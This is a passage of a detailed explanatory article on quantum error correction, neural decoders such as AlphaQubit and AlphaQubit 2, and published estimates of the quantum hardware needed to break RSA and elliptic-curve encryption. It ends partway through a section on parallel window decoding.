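# AI, quantum error correction and the date when public-key encryption can be broken

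## Quantum error correction and what a code-breaking machine needs

A quantum computer stores and processes information in qubits, which are physical systems, such as superconducting circuits, trapped ions or single atoms, whose quantum behavior engineers can control. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of the two. A register of many qubits can hold a superposition of every number it could represent. This brings no known advantage for most computing tasks, but a very large one for a few, including the problems that underlie most public-key cryptography.

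Public-key cryptography lets two parties who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line, and lets anyone check a digital signature with the signer's published key. The two dominant families are RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. RSA, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number into two primes. Elliptic-curve cryptography depends on the difficulty of a related problem, computing discrete logarithms among the points of a curve. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reports that elliptic curves protect web traffic, software and firmware updates, the secure boot of operating systems, encrypted messaging, electronic passports and administrators' access to cloud servers.

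A cryptographically relevant quantum computer, or CRQC, is a machine that can break these schemes in a useful time. None exists yet, and the main obstacle is noise. On good hardware, a two-qubit operation fails roughly once in several hundred tries, but an attack requires tens of millions of operations or more. Quantum error correction lowers the error rate enough to run an attack by spreading each unit of information over many qubits, and these extra qubits account for most of the machine's size.

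### What Shor's algorithm breaks

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast quantum method for both problems. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, outline how it factors a number N. The method starts with a random number g and uses the remainders that its powers g, g², g³ and so on leave when divided by N. These remainders repeat after some period r. If r is even, the numbers just below and just above g to the power r/2 usually share factors with N, which an ordinary computer can extract quickly. For N = 15 and g = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so r is 4. Raising g to half that period gives 7² = 49, and its neighbors 48 and 50 share the factors 3 and 5 with 15.

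No known method can find the period for a 2,048-bit number, a common RSA key size, on an ordinary computer in a realistic time. A quantum computer puts the exponent into a superposition of all its possible values and computes the remainder for all of them together. A final step, the quantum Fourier transform, makes the wrong answers largely cancel, so that a measurement reveals the period. Nearly all the computation goes into the middle step, raising g to a power. This breaks down into multiplications, then additions, and finally Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit if two others are both 1. An error-corrected machine cannot perform a Toffoli gate directly and must prepare and consume special "magic states" to do so, so the number of Toffoli gates largely determines how long an attack takes.

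The method is much the same for elliptic curves. The private key is a number k, and the public key is the point reached by adding a fixed starting point to itself k times. Period finding recovers k. Elliptic-curve keys are almost ten times shorter than RSA keys of similar strength against ordinary computers. Their short length has been their selling point, but it also makes them easier than RSA keys for a quantum computer to break.

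Post-quantum cryptography replaces RSA and elliptic curves in key exchange and signatures. Its schemes run on ordinary computers and rely on problems for which nobody knows a fast quantum algorithm. In 2024 the US standardized ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions with extra algebraic symmetry. Symmetric ciphers such as AES, which encrypt most of the data once both sides hold a key, can stay in use because Shor's algorithm does not apply to them.

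### One round of the surface code

Quantum error correction encodes one protected qubit, called a logical qubit, in the joint state of many noisy hardware qubits, called physical qubits, and checks only relations among them. It cannot keep three copies and take a vote, as ordinary error correction can, because reading a qubit destroys its superposition and quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state.

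The best-tested scheme is the surface code. Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024), in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, ran a version on Willow, a superconducting chip with 105 qubits. A seven-by-seven grid of 49 data qubits held the information, and 48 measure qubits sat between them. (Four more qubits drained off a particular kind of fault.)

At the start of a round, the control electronics reset the measure qubits. Each measure qubit then interacts one at a time with the data qubits beside it, four in the interior of the grid and two at the edge. The electronics read out each measure qubit as a single bit, the parity, which shows whether an even or odd number of its neighbors have flipped. Half of these parity checks detect bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, and the other half detect phase flips, which reverse the sign between the two parts of a superposition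 and have no counterpart in ordinary bits. No check reveals the value of the logical qubit, so its superposition survives.

The results of these checks over successive rounds are called the syndrome. Software compares each result with that of the same check one round earlier and flags any change. A flipped data qubit in the interior changes the results of the two checks on either side of it. A faulty readout changes the result of one check in one round, and the result changes back in the next. On Willow, about 9% of the four-neighbor check results changed in each round, so several flags per round are normal.

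The decoder, a classical program, then has to infer what went wrong. Two flips in a row cancel at the check they share, so a chain of errors shows up only at its two ends, and several different chains can fit the same flags. One common method, minimum-weight perfect matching, pairs up the flags in the way that requires the fewest or most likely errors. Software usually records the flips and adjusts the final reading, rather than sending a corrective pulse to the chip. To test its memory, Google's team prepared a known logical state, ran up to 250 rounds, measured all the data qubits, and checked whether the corrected answer matched the initial state.

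### Threshold, distance and Λ

The code distance d is the smallest number of physical errors that can corrupt the logical qubit unnoticed. In the seven-by-seven grid d is 7, because seven flips in a line from one edge to the other disturb no check at all. Fewer will do if the decoder guesses wrong. When four qubits in such a line have flipped, the flags look the same as if the other three had, and the decoder prefers three errors to four. A failure therefore takes about (d+1)/2 errors at once, and this is the exponent in the scaling relation for the surface code:

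ε(d) ∝ (p / t)^((d+1)/2)

Here ε(d) is the logical error rate per round at distance d, p is the physical error rate and t is the threshold. If p is below t, enlarging the grid reduces the logical error rate exponentially. If p is above t, each extra qubit adds more errors than the code removes, as the introductory guide *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) explains. The simulations in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) put the threshold between about 0.5% and 1.1% per gate, depending on the details of the noise.

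The suppression factor Λ is the gain from one step up in distance, from d to d+2:

ε(d+2) = ε(d) / Λ, with Λ ≈ t / p

A surface-code logical qubit of code distance d takes about 2d² − 1 physical qubits, which is 17 at distance 3, 97 at distance 7 and 1,249 at distance 25.

Willow was the first processor to show the surface code working clearly below threshold. The supplement to the Willow paper gives logical error rates per round of 0.650% at distance 3, 0.303% at distance 5 and 0.143% at distance 7. These rates were obtained with the more accurate of two offline decoders, a neural network of the AlphaQubit line. Each increase in distance cuts the rate by slightly more than half, and the fitted reduction factor, Λ, is 2.14. The distance-7 qubit kept its information for 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip.

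The result is a proof of principle, still far from an attack. Extrapolating from Λ = 2.14, Google Quantum AI and collaborators estimate that a logical qubit with one error in a million rounds would need distance 27 and 1,457 physical qubits. An attack on RSA needs an error rate nearer one in 10¹⁵, and the same extrapolation then gives distance 81 and some 13,000 physical qubits per logical qubit. Better hardware would reduce these requirements quickly, because the formula raises the physical error rate to a power that grows with distance. Halving that rate would cut the distance-27 qubit's logical error rate about ten-thousandfold.

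The relation also assumes that errors occur more or less independently. To look for the point where this assumption fails, the team ran a simpler code, which protects against only one type of flip, at distances up to 29. The logical error rate stopped falling at about one in 10¹⁰. About once an hour, a burst of errors hit some 30 neighboring qubits together, and the team did not know the cause. At that rate, many bursts would occur during an attack that runs for days.

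### Why the decoder has to keep up

A superconducting chip completes a round of error correction in about one microsecond (1.1 on Willow), so the decoder has two time limits. Its throughput must match the rate at which the chip produces rounds. Its latency, the time between the last round and the decoder's output, determines how soon the computation can continue.

A quantum computer must decode syndromes while a computation runs, because its next operation after a T gate or a Toffoli gate depends on a logical measurement that cannot be interpreted until the decoder has processed all the earlier syndromes. If the machine only stored information, the syndromes could be saved and decoded later. During a computation, the chip keeps producing syndromes while the decoder works, because the qubits still need protecting. *ADaPT* (2026), a paper on faster decoding, defines the backlog problem as syndrome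 data arriving faster than the decoder processes them.

The delay compounds with each gate that depends on decoded data. If the ratio is 1.1, so that the decoder is 10% too slow, data from the first T seconds take 1.1 × T seconds to decode, and the first dependent gate waits until then. More data arrive in the meantime, so the second gate waits until 1.1 × 1.1 × T. After a hundred such gates, the running time has grown by a factor of nearly 14,000, and an attack on an elliptic curve involves some 70 million Toffoli gates. A decoder that falls behind at all therefore makes a long computation impossible, however accurate it is.

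Engineers avoid the backlog by cutting the stream of syndromes into overlapping windows, usually d rounds long, and finalizing the corrections in the older part of each window before moving on. *Parallel window decoding enables scalable fault tolerant quantum computation* (2022) showed in simulation that many processors can work on separate windows simultaneously, and that 16 processors gave more than a tenfold speed-up. In principle, adding classical hardware can therefore increase throughput. Google's real-time decoder on a 72-qubit Willow chip used a similar approach and kept pace for a million rounds at distance 5. It was faster but less accurate than the neural network working offline on the same data, with a logical error rate of 0.35% per round against 0.27%. The neural network took 24 microseconds per round, about twenty times too slow for real-time use.

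Latency is harder to improve. The real-time decoder took 63 microseconds on average to respond, at a code distance far below what an attack requires. Babbush and colleagues assume a control system that reacts in 10 microseconds. At that speed, with their 50% overhead, 70 million gates take 18 minutes, which is their published run time. With a reaction time of 63 microseconds, the same attack would take nearly two hours. Machines made of atoms or ions are far slower, with rounds closer to a millisecond, so their decoders have correspondingly more time.

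### Published machine sizes

Estimates of how many physical qubits an attack needs have been falling since the first ones were made. Gidney and Ekerå collected earlier figures for RSA-2048, including 6.5 billion in 2009 and one billion in 2012, though these rest on different assumptions about the hardware. Their own estimate, in 2019, was 20 million. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, Gidney (2025) kept the 2019 hardware assumptions and cut the estimate about twentyfold.

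In Gidney's design, the algorithm holds about 1,400 logical qubits at its busiest moment. Of these, 1,280 are idle in a dense form of storage that uses 430 physical qubits each, for a total of 550,400. Another 131 are in active use at distance d = 25 and take 1,352 each, slightly more than 2d² − 1 because the patches need space between them. That adds 177,112. A work area with six factories for magic states adds 170,352. The total is 897,864 physical qubits, which Gidney rounds up to a million to leave some slack. One run takes about 12 hours, and the attack needs about nine runs.

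Two further estimates appeared in March 2026, both for attacks on 256-bit elliptic curves. Babbush and colleagues, mostly at Google, found circuits that use either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. Gidney's attack on RSA takes 6.5 billion Toffoli gates. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), Cain, Xu and colleagues at Oratomic and Caltech planned a neutral-atom machine to run the Google circuits. It uses quantum LDPC codes, which pack logical qubits far more densely than the surface code.

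| Estimate | Target | Hardware | Physical qubits | Run time | Assumed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting, flat grid | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting, flat grid | Under 1 million | Under a week | 0.1% |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Superconducting, flat grid | Under 500,000 | 18 or 23 minutes | 0.1% |
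| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Neutral atoms, movable | 9,739; 11,961; about 26,000 | About 900 days; 264 days; 10 days | 0.070% to 0.093% |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable. The third has a different target, and the fourth also uses different hardware and a different code. The headline figure in the fourth row can mislead because smaller machines take much longer. Cain and colleagues give 264 days for the middle design and 10 for the largest, and their time per gate implies about 900 days for the smallest. The 10-day version depends on running many gates in parallel by methods that researchers have tested only on a small scale, and Cain and colleagues call that estimate preliminary. They estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 102,000 atoms and 97 days.

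The Google figure has a different weakness. To avoid providing a blueprint, the authors withheld their circuits and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic demonstration that a secret circuit of the stated size gives correct answers on 9,000 random test inputs. The proof is good evidence for the gate and logical-qubit counts, but it does not cover the step from logical qubits to half a million physical ones, which rests on conventional modeling.

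All four rows assume hardware somewhat better than Google had in 2024. Babbush and colleagues describe an error rate of 0.1% as consistent with a scaled-up version of existing chips, but the Willow supplement reports a median two-qubit gate error of 0.26% on the 72-qubit Willow chip. This 2.6-fold difference largely explains why extrapolating from Willow's own scaling gives 13,000 physical qubits, compared with 1,352 in Gidney's design.

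### The largest experiments of late 2026

The machines of late 2026 are small compared with these requirements, but the quality of their qubits has improved fast. In October, Quantinuum announced that Helios, its 98-qubit trapped-ion computer, had stored logical qubits with about five errors per million rounds. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reported this as a record low. Helios used a color code, a relative of the surface code, at distances 3, 5 and 7. According to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity*, each increase in distance reduced errors by a factor of about 12, compared with 2.14 on Willow, and the largest logical qubit used only 37 physical qubits.

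From that scaling, Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits would provide 100 logical qubits with error rates of one in a trillion. At the same ratio, the 1,200 logical qubits of the elliptic-curve attack would need 360,000 physical qubits, not counting any factories for magic states. The projection also covers only errors in storage. A simple operation between two logical qubits failed about seven times in 100,000, more than ten times as often as storage. The physicist Steven Flammia, who was not involved in the work, said it remains to be seen whether error rates stay low in more complex operations. Ions are also slower than superconducting chips, with basic operations that Babbush and colleagues estimate take 100 to 1,000 times as long.

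Experiments that compute with logical qubits are further behind. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reported that in November Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran an optimization algorithm on 12 logical qubits made from 97 physical ones, using 2,132 physical two-qubit gates. The researchers did not claim that the computation as a whole was fault-tolerant.

Larger counts of logical qubits have been reported, but they need careful interpretation. Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms, but the code has distance 2, so it can detect a single error but cannot locate or correct it (Ivezic, 2026, *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*). An unconfirmed news report describes a calculation on 70 error-corrected logical qubits (Rojas, 2026, *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*), but that count means little without the code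 distance and error rate.

Cain and colleagues cite fault-tolerant operation on up to 500 neutral-atom qubits and, in a separate experiment, an array that held 6,100 atoms without computing with them. That array is close in size to their smallest design. Nobody has combined that size with the error rates, speed and months of continuous running that the design requires.

Public-key encryption becomes breakable when engineers can build the machine an attack needs. More efficient circuits and denser codes reduce the size of that machine, while cleaner qubits, steadier calibration and larger chips improve what engineers can build. A better decoder does both, because it raises Λ on existing hardware. On the same Willow data, the neural network reached a Λ of 2.14 and the best matching-based decoder reached 2.04. At one logical error per million rounds, that difference reduces the required code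 distance from 29 to 27, and the number of physical qubits per logical qubit from 1,681 to 1,457.

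## AlphaQubit and AlphaQubit 2

The neural network that reached the higher Λ on Willow belongs to AlphaQubit, a line of decoders that Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI develop together. It differs from matching mainly in how it gets its information about the noise. A matching decoder needs an error model in advance, in the form of a graph that gives each possible error a probability and connects the flags it would raise. The graph treats errors as local and independent, but real chips also have errors that don't fit this model. A qubit can leak, which means it jumps from the two states that represent 0 and 1 to a higher one, stays there for a while and can pass the excitation to its neighbors. In cross-talk, an operation on one pair of qubits disturbs others nearby. Both leakage and cross-talk raise flags across checks and rounds that the graph does not connect.

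Ordinary errors can also mislead a matching decoder. When a qubit suffers a bit flip and a phase flip together, both kinds of parity check detect an error, but plain matching decodes the two kinds separately and loses the correlation between them. A refinement called correlated matching recovers part of it.

A neural network can learn such patterns from examples. Baireuther and colleagues showed this early on in *Machine-learning-assisted correction of correlated qubit errors in a topological code* (2018). They trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from each round to the next, on simulated runs of the surface code, using only data that a real experiment could supply. Even without a noise model, the network made fewer errors than plain matching because it learned how bit flips and phase flips occur together. By 2023, other groups had tried trained decoders on recordings from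 Sycamore, Google's earlier processor, and roughly matched existing decoders without beating the best.

### How AlphaQubit decodes a run

The network described in *Learning high-accuracy error decoding for quantum processors* (Bausch, Senior and colleagues, 2024) outputs the probability that errors have flipped the final reading of the logical qubit, rather than a list of the physical errors. If that probability is above one half, the software inverts the reading. Training works because the experimenters know which state they prepared, so they can tell for every run whether errors flipped the reading.

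The network receives up to four numbers for each parity check in each round. The first two are the result of the check and whether it has changed since the previous round. The second can be calculated from the results, but the network learned better with both. The other two are the probability that the qubit measured for the check had leaked and the change in that probability since the previous round. Both depend on analog readout. To read a superconducting qubit, the electronics send a microwave pulse to a resonator attached to it and record the amplitude and phase of the returning signal. They normally round this noisy signal to 0 or 1 and discard the rest. AlphaQubit can instead take the probability that the qubit was in state 1, so that a doubtful reading counts for less.

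For each parity check, the network keeps a vector, a list of numbers that summarizes what has happened there so far. A code of distance d has d² − 1 checks, so there are 24 vectors at distance 5 and 120 at distance 11. Every round then goes through the same steps:

1. The network turns the new inputs for each check into a vector and adds it to the stored one. It scales the sum by 0.707 to keep the numbers from growing round after round.
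2. Three transformer layers exchange information among the checks. Transformers also underlie large language models, and their central operation, attention, updates each vector using all the others, with weights that depend on their contents. Flags at the two ends of a long error chain can thus influence each other directly. Convolutions, which combine each check with those around it, handle local patterns.
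3. The updated vectors become the memory for the next round.

After the last round, a readout network arranges the vectors on the grid of data qubits, averages them along rows or columns, and computes the probability of a logical flip. Because AlphaQubit applies the same block in every round, it can decode runs of any length. Bausch and colleagues trained it on runs of at most 25 rounds, and it stayed accurate in simulated runs of 100,000 rounds.

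A quantum chip cannot supply enough runs to train such a network from scratch, so the team trained it in two stages. They first used up to two billion simulated runs, comparing three noise models: one fitted to the flags Sycamore produced, one built from the chip's calibration measurements, and a generic one for superconducting hardware. They then fine-tuned the network on recordings from the chip itself. A penalty kept the network's parameters near their earlier values, so that a small amount of real data could adjust what the network had learned without overwriting it.

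### Results on Sycamore

The Sycamore recordings covered distance-3 surface codes at four places on the chip and a distance-5 code at one. Each run lasted 1 to 25 rounds. For each code, location and type of stored state, the team used 325,000 runs for fine-tuning and another 325,000 for testing, then swapped the two sets.

AlphaQubit's logical error rate was 2.901% per round at distance 3 and 2.748% at distance 5. The best previous decoder, which used tensor networks, had error rates of 3.028% and 2.915%. Tensor-network decoding approximately adds up the probabilities of all the error patterns that fit the flags, and it is very accurate but far too slow for larger codes. For the distance-5 code, Google's *AlphaQubit tackles one of quantum computing's biggest challenges* (2024) reports that AlphaQubit made 6% fewer errors than tensor-network decoding and 30% fewer than correlated matching.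 The comparison with correlated matching matters more in practice because that method is fast enough to use on larger codes.

After pretraining on the same fitted noise model that the tensor-network decoder used, AlphaQubit only matched that decoder. It did better after fine-tuning on real data from Sycamore, which is good evidence that it had learned something about the processor's noise that the noise model lacked. However, the published error rates come from averaging the outputs of 20 separately trained networks. At distance 5, averaging lowered the error rate by 0.08 percentage points, about half of AlphaQubit's 0.17-point lead over the tensor-network decoder.

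Better decoding could not compensate for the limits of Sycamore's hardware. With AlphaQubit, Λ on Sycamore was 1.056, versus 1.039 with the tensor-network decoder, so going from 17 to 49 physical qubits reduced the logical error rate by only about 5%. Willow's Λ of more than 2 came mostly from better hardware.

### Larger codes in simulation

No chip at the time could hold a surface code beyond distance 5, so Bausch and colleagues simulated codes up to distance 11, which takes 241 physical qubits. Their simulator included leakage, cross-talk and analog readout, with noise well below Sycamore's. They also tested the analog inputs on this simulated data.

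AlphaQubit had the lowest error rate at every distance. Correlated matching, which the team had also extended to use analog readout, made 1.25 times as many errors at distances 3 and 11, and 1.4 times as many at distance 9. At distance 11, AlphaQubit failed about 6 times per million rounds. With readings rounded to 0 or 1, it failed about 9 times, so using the analog signal cut errors by roughly a third.

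The network's output is also a reliable measure of confidence. When it gave an 80% probability of a logical flip, a flip had occurred in about 80% of cases. Discarding the least certain 0.2% of 25-round runs at distance 11 reduced the error rate about twentyfold. Magic-state factories could use this method because they can reject a doubtful state and start again, whereas a computation cannot discard its data partway through. These factories account for a major part of the resources an attack needs.

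Fine-tuning needed more samples as the code grew. At distance 11, fine-tuning on 100,000 to a million samples from the realistic simulator did not significantly improve on pretraining. A significant improvement took about ten million samples, compared with the 325,000 that were enough on Sycamore. One likely reason is that a good decoder at this distance fails in only about 0.025% of 25-round runs, which leaves few hard cases to learn from. Bausch and colleagues consider ten million samples realistic for an experiment, but they had no evidence for larger codes.

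AlphaQubit was also about twenty times too slow for live use on Willow. Attention compares every check with every other, so the work per round grows roughly as d⁴, as the survey *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) points out. The number of comparisons rises almost 700-fold between distance 5 and distance 25, although parallel hardware keeps decoding time from rising nearly as much. Bausch and colleagues had not tried to optimize for speed. They measured throughput 10 to 100 times below the target at distances up to 25, but had not trained the network beyond distance 11.

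### What AlphaQubit 2 changed

In December 2025, Senior, Edlich and colleagues introduced AlphaQubit 2 in *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (2025). They kept the idea of one vector per parity check but redesigned the network to run faster. In the first AlphaQubit, the transformer layers ran inside the round-by-round loop, so the hardware had to finish all the attention work for one round before starting the next. In AlphaQubit 2, only a light recurrent layer, which updates each check separately, still runs step by step. The transformer layers process each time step independently, so a processor can work on many steps in parallel. The network also compresses groups of three to six rounds into a single step, which Senior and colleagues report does not reduce accuracy.

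The full version of AlphaQubit 2 has about 32 million parameters, six times as many as the first AlphaQubit, but runs 9.6 times faster at distance 11. Part of the speedup comes from the newer generation of Google's AI chips on which it was timed. A smaller real-time version is six times faster than the full version.

Training also changed so that one network learns many code distances, starting mostly with small codes and moving on to large ones. During simulated runs, the network is also trained to predict what a noise-free measurement of the logical qubit would show at intermediate points, which gives it feedback throughout the run instead of once at the end. This requires a simulator, because measuring the qubit in a real experiment would end the run.

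AlphaQubit 2 also decodes the color code, the family of codes that Quantinuum used for its logical qubits on Helios. Color codes may need fewer physical qubits than the surface code and make some logical operations easier, but they are harder to decode. Earlier decoders were either fast but inaccurate or accurate but very slow.

The table lists results on data recorded from a physical chip separately from results on simulated data. The comparison in the first two rows is Libra, Google's ensemble of matching decoders, which reached a Λ of 2.04 on Willow.

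| Version | Data | Code and distance | Logical errors per round | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Willow recordings | Surface, 3 to 7 | Similar to the first AlphaQubit, fewer than Libra | Not real-time |
| Real-time | Willow recordings | Surface, 3 to 7 | Close to the full version, fewer than Libra | 0.85 to 0.97 µs |
| Full | Simulated | Surface, 11 | 1.89 × 10⁻⁶ | About six times the real-time version's |
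| Real-time | Simulated | Surface, 11 | 3.73 × 10⁻⁶ | Under 1 µs |
| Full | Simulated | Surface, 23 | 7.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 30 µs |
| Real-time | Simulated | Color, 9 | More than the full version | Under 1 µs |
| Full | Simulated | Color, 27 | 8.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | Under 100 µs |

On real data, AlphaQubit 2 is about as accurate as its predecessor, but it is faster, handles larger codes and also decodes the color code. Perhaps the most useful advance is that its real-time version made fewer errors on Willow recordings than both the matching decoder that Google had run live and Libra, which is slower but more accurate than the matching decoder.

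The simulated results at large distances need more caution. Senior and colleagues chose a physical error rate of 0.15%, which gives a Λ of about 5 and assumes that hardware improves about as much again as it did from Sycamore to Willow. They also used the generic noise model, without the leakage and cross-talk included in the simulations for the first AlphaQubit. Under these conditions, AlphaQubit 2 came close to Libra at distance 23 but did not beat it. These tests establish that the network can scale up, but they cannot show whether it would learn the particular noise of a large chip, and the ability to learn such noise is the main reason to prefer a neural network.

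For the color code, the claim of near-optimal accuracy rests partly on extrapolation. Tesseract, the near-optimal decoder used as the standard, was too slow to run at large distances, so Senior and colleagues extended a straight line from its results at distances 5 and 7. AlphaQubit 2 followed that line closely up to distance 23 but fell short at 27, where training became more difficult and expensive.

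The network hasn't been tested on runs as long as an attack would need, either. It was trained on at most 168 rounds and stayed stable for a million, with a small loss of accuracy at distances 19 and 23. A million rounds last about a second on a superconducting chip, and the 18-minute attack on an elliptic curve would take about a billion. All these tests also measured only storage, while an attack needs a decoder that follows logical operations between qubits. Google had already decoded such operations with a neural network in a color-code experiment on Willow, though only at small scale.

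### Throughput and latency

"Real-time" in the AlphaQubit 2 paper refers to throughput. Senior and colleagues fed the decoder streams of 100,800 rounds and divided the total time by the number of rounds. The real-time version stayed under one microsecond per round up to distance 11 for the surface code and distance 9 for the color code. It ran on Trillium, an AI accelerator that Google sells access to, without custom electronics. For the color code, the fastest existing decoder met that speed only at distance 3 and made more errors.

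In these tests, the decoder ran without a connection to a working quantum processor and received data at a simulated rate of one round per microsecond. The timing excluded the electronics that read the qubits and the link between the processor and the decoder. Google's matching decoder, by contrast, did run alongside a live Willow chip at distance 5. However, the neural network's computation takes the same time regardless of how many errors occur, while matching slows down when errors are frequent.

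Latency is a weaker point. Senior and colleagues put it below 500 microseconds and say they have not yet tried to reduce it. The decoder collects blocks of 24 to 96 rounds and processes the rounds in each block together, which improves throughput but increases latency. With a reaction time of 500 microseconds instead of 10, the 18-minute attack on an elliptic curve would take nearly 15 hours.

The distances are also still too small for an attack using superconducting hardware. Gidney's RSA design uses distance 25 for its active qubits. At distance 23, the full AlphaQubit 2 needs 30 microseconds per round, about thirty times too long. The real-time design needs 6 microseconds, and its network is too small to give useful error rates at that distance. Senior and colleagues expect to close the gap with lower-precision arithmetic, better-optimized software, newer accelerators and an intermediate-sized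 network, or failing that, with custom chips. These are all conventional methods, but nobody has yet demonstrated them in combination at distance 23.

On the much slower atom and ion machines, even the full version of AlphaQubit 2 decodes fast enough to keep up at distance 27, with a latency shorter than a single round. This result does not directly apply to the neutral-atom design of Cain and colleagues, because that design uses quantum LDPC codes and Senior and colleagues trained AlphaQubit 2 only on surface and color codes.

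### What accuracy is worth in qubits

At a target of 10⁻¹⁰ rather than one error in a million rounds, the neural network's higher Λ saves more qubits. Willow's distance-7 qubit starts from 0.00143 per round, so the code has to grow until the rate has fallen by a factor of 14.3 million. Each increase of two in distance divides it by Λ, so the required distance is:

d = 7 + 2 × ln(0.00143 / 10⁻¹⁰) / ln Λ

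With Λ = 2.04, the figure for the best matching decoder, this takes 23.1 steps. Distance can grow only in whole steps, so the code needs 24, which means distance 55 and 2 × 55² − 1 = 6,049 physical qubits. With Λ = 2.14, the neural network's figure, it takes 21.7 steps, rounded up to 22, which means distance 51 and 5,201 physical qubits. The neural network therefore reduces the number of physical qubits per logical qubit by 848, or 14%.

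Both values of Λ come from *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, each with an uncertainty of 0.02. The matching decoder's error rate at distance 7 was actually higher, at 0.00171, but starting from that rate still gives distance 55. Rounding to whole steps slightly overstates the saving, which is about 11% without rounding, or 12% if each decoder also starts from its own error rate. The calculation also assumes that Λ stays constant from distance 7 to distances above 50, where nobody has tested it.

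A better decoder saves a smaller share of the qubits as hardware improves. For a long extrapolation, the number of qubits varies roughly as 1/(ln Λ)². The neural network's Λ on Willow is about 5% higher than the matching decoder's. An advantage of that size saves about 12% of the qubits when Λ is near 2, 6% when Λ is 4.3, and 4% when Λ is 10.

Simulated data for better hardware support the same conclusion. *Learning to Decode the Surface Code with a Recurrent, Transformer-Based Neural Network* (Bausch, Senior and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the AlphaQubit paper, reports distance-11 error rates of 5.37 per million rounds for the network and 6.74 for correlated matching. The average Λ was almost the same, 4.28 for the network and 4.33 for matching. Extrapolating to an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰ gives distance 27 and 1,457 physical qubits for both decoders. The network's 20% lower error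 rate saves no qubits because the improvement is smaller than the gain from one step in distance.

Near the threshold, by contrast, extra qubits bring little benefit. In the simulations of *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026), with a physical error rate of 0.5% and a matching decoder, going from distance 3 to 17 reduced logical errors only about fifteenfold while using 34 times as many qubits. A small gain in Λ can therefore save many qubits. On Sycamore, raising Λ from 1.039 to 1.056 would have cut the number of physical qubits per logical qubit from about 2.1 million to about 1 million. No one would build either machine, and Λ is too uncertain for the exact figures to be meaningful, but they show why accurate decoders looked so valuable on early chips.

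Better qubits reduce the number needed by far more. Halving Willow's physical error rate would, by the ideal scaling relation, double Λ to 4.28 and cut the distance-7 error rate sixteenfold. The code would then reach 10⁻¹⁰ at distance 27, with 72% fewer physical qubits than at distance 51. Real chips gain somewhat less. When Google's team deliberately added errors on Willow, the logical error rate scaled as a power of the physical error rate, with an exponent about 80% of the ideal value. With that exponent, the code would need distance 29 and 1,681 physical qubits.

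## Other neural decoders, on hardware and for denser codes

AlphaQubit 2 reached real-time speed, but without a live quantum processor attached. In May 2026, researchers in Shenzhen reported that a tiny neural network connected to a working superconducting chip had corrected qubits in the middle of a run. That year, other groups extended learned decoding to larger surface codes and to quantum LDPC codes, for which conventional decoders are weaker.

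### A live correction loop in Shenzhen

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder*, ran their network on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire for a particular job. An FPGA has much less computing power than the accelerators that run AlphaQubit 2, but it sits inside the control electronics and always returns its result after the same delay. To make the network fit, the team gave it a single recurrent layer of 32 units and rounded its parameters to 6-bit integers. They trained separate copies for the two kinds of parity check.

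The team used 17 of the chip's 66 qubits for a distance-3 surface code. After each readout pulse, the electronics take 222 nanoseconds to sample the signal and 20 to turn the results into flags. The network takes 124 nanoseconds, updating the record of corrections takes 4, and other electronic delays add 180. The whole loop, from the end of the readout pulse to the start of a correcting pulse, takes 550 nanoseconds, well within the chip's 1.25-microsecond round.

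The network's logical error rate was 6.9% per round, compared with 7.2% for plain matching run offline. Each figure has an uncertainty of 0.2 percentage points, so this test does not show which decoder is more accurate.

Recording corrections in software is not enough before a T gate, because the gate turns an earlier bit flip into an error that cannot be recorded this way. The electronics have to correct the qubit first. Yang and colleagues tested this with a T-type rotation on the logical qubit. When they deliberately added errors, live correction preserved clearly more of the signal than no correction. However, the rotation was not fault-tolerant, and the team kept only runs in which certain check results did not change between rounds.

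A distance-3 code can correct only one error at a time, and the experiment's error rate of 7% per round is about ten times Willow's at the same distance. The experiment used only one code size, so Λ cannot be calculated from it. Scaling up will be hard because the number of parity checks grows from 8 at distance 3 to 624 at distance 25. Yang and colleagues estimate that the best current FPGAs could hold this type of network up to about distance 13.

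### Networks that decode separate windows

When conventional decoders work on overlapping windows in parallel, they produce a list of physical corrections for each window, and software reconciles the lists where windows meet. AlphaQubit outputs a single probability for a whole run, so it has no lists of corrections to reconcile.

In *Learning to Decode in Parallel*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained an AlphaQubit-type network to give one answer per window instead. Each window has a core of d rounds and a buffer of d rounds on each side. The network estimates whether errors in the core flipped the logical qubit, and an odd number of flips across all the windows means the logical qubit has flipped overall.

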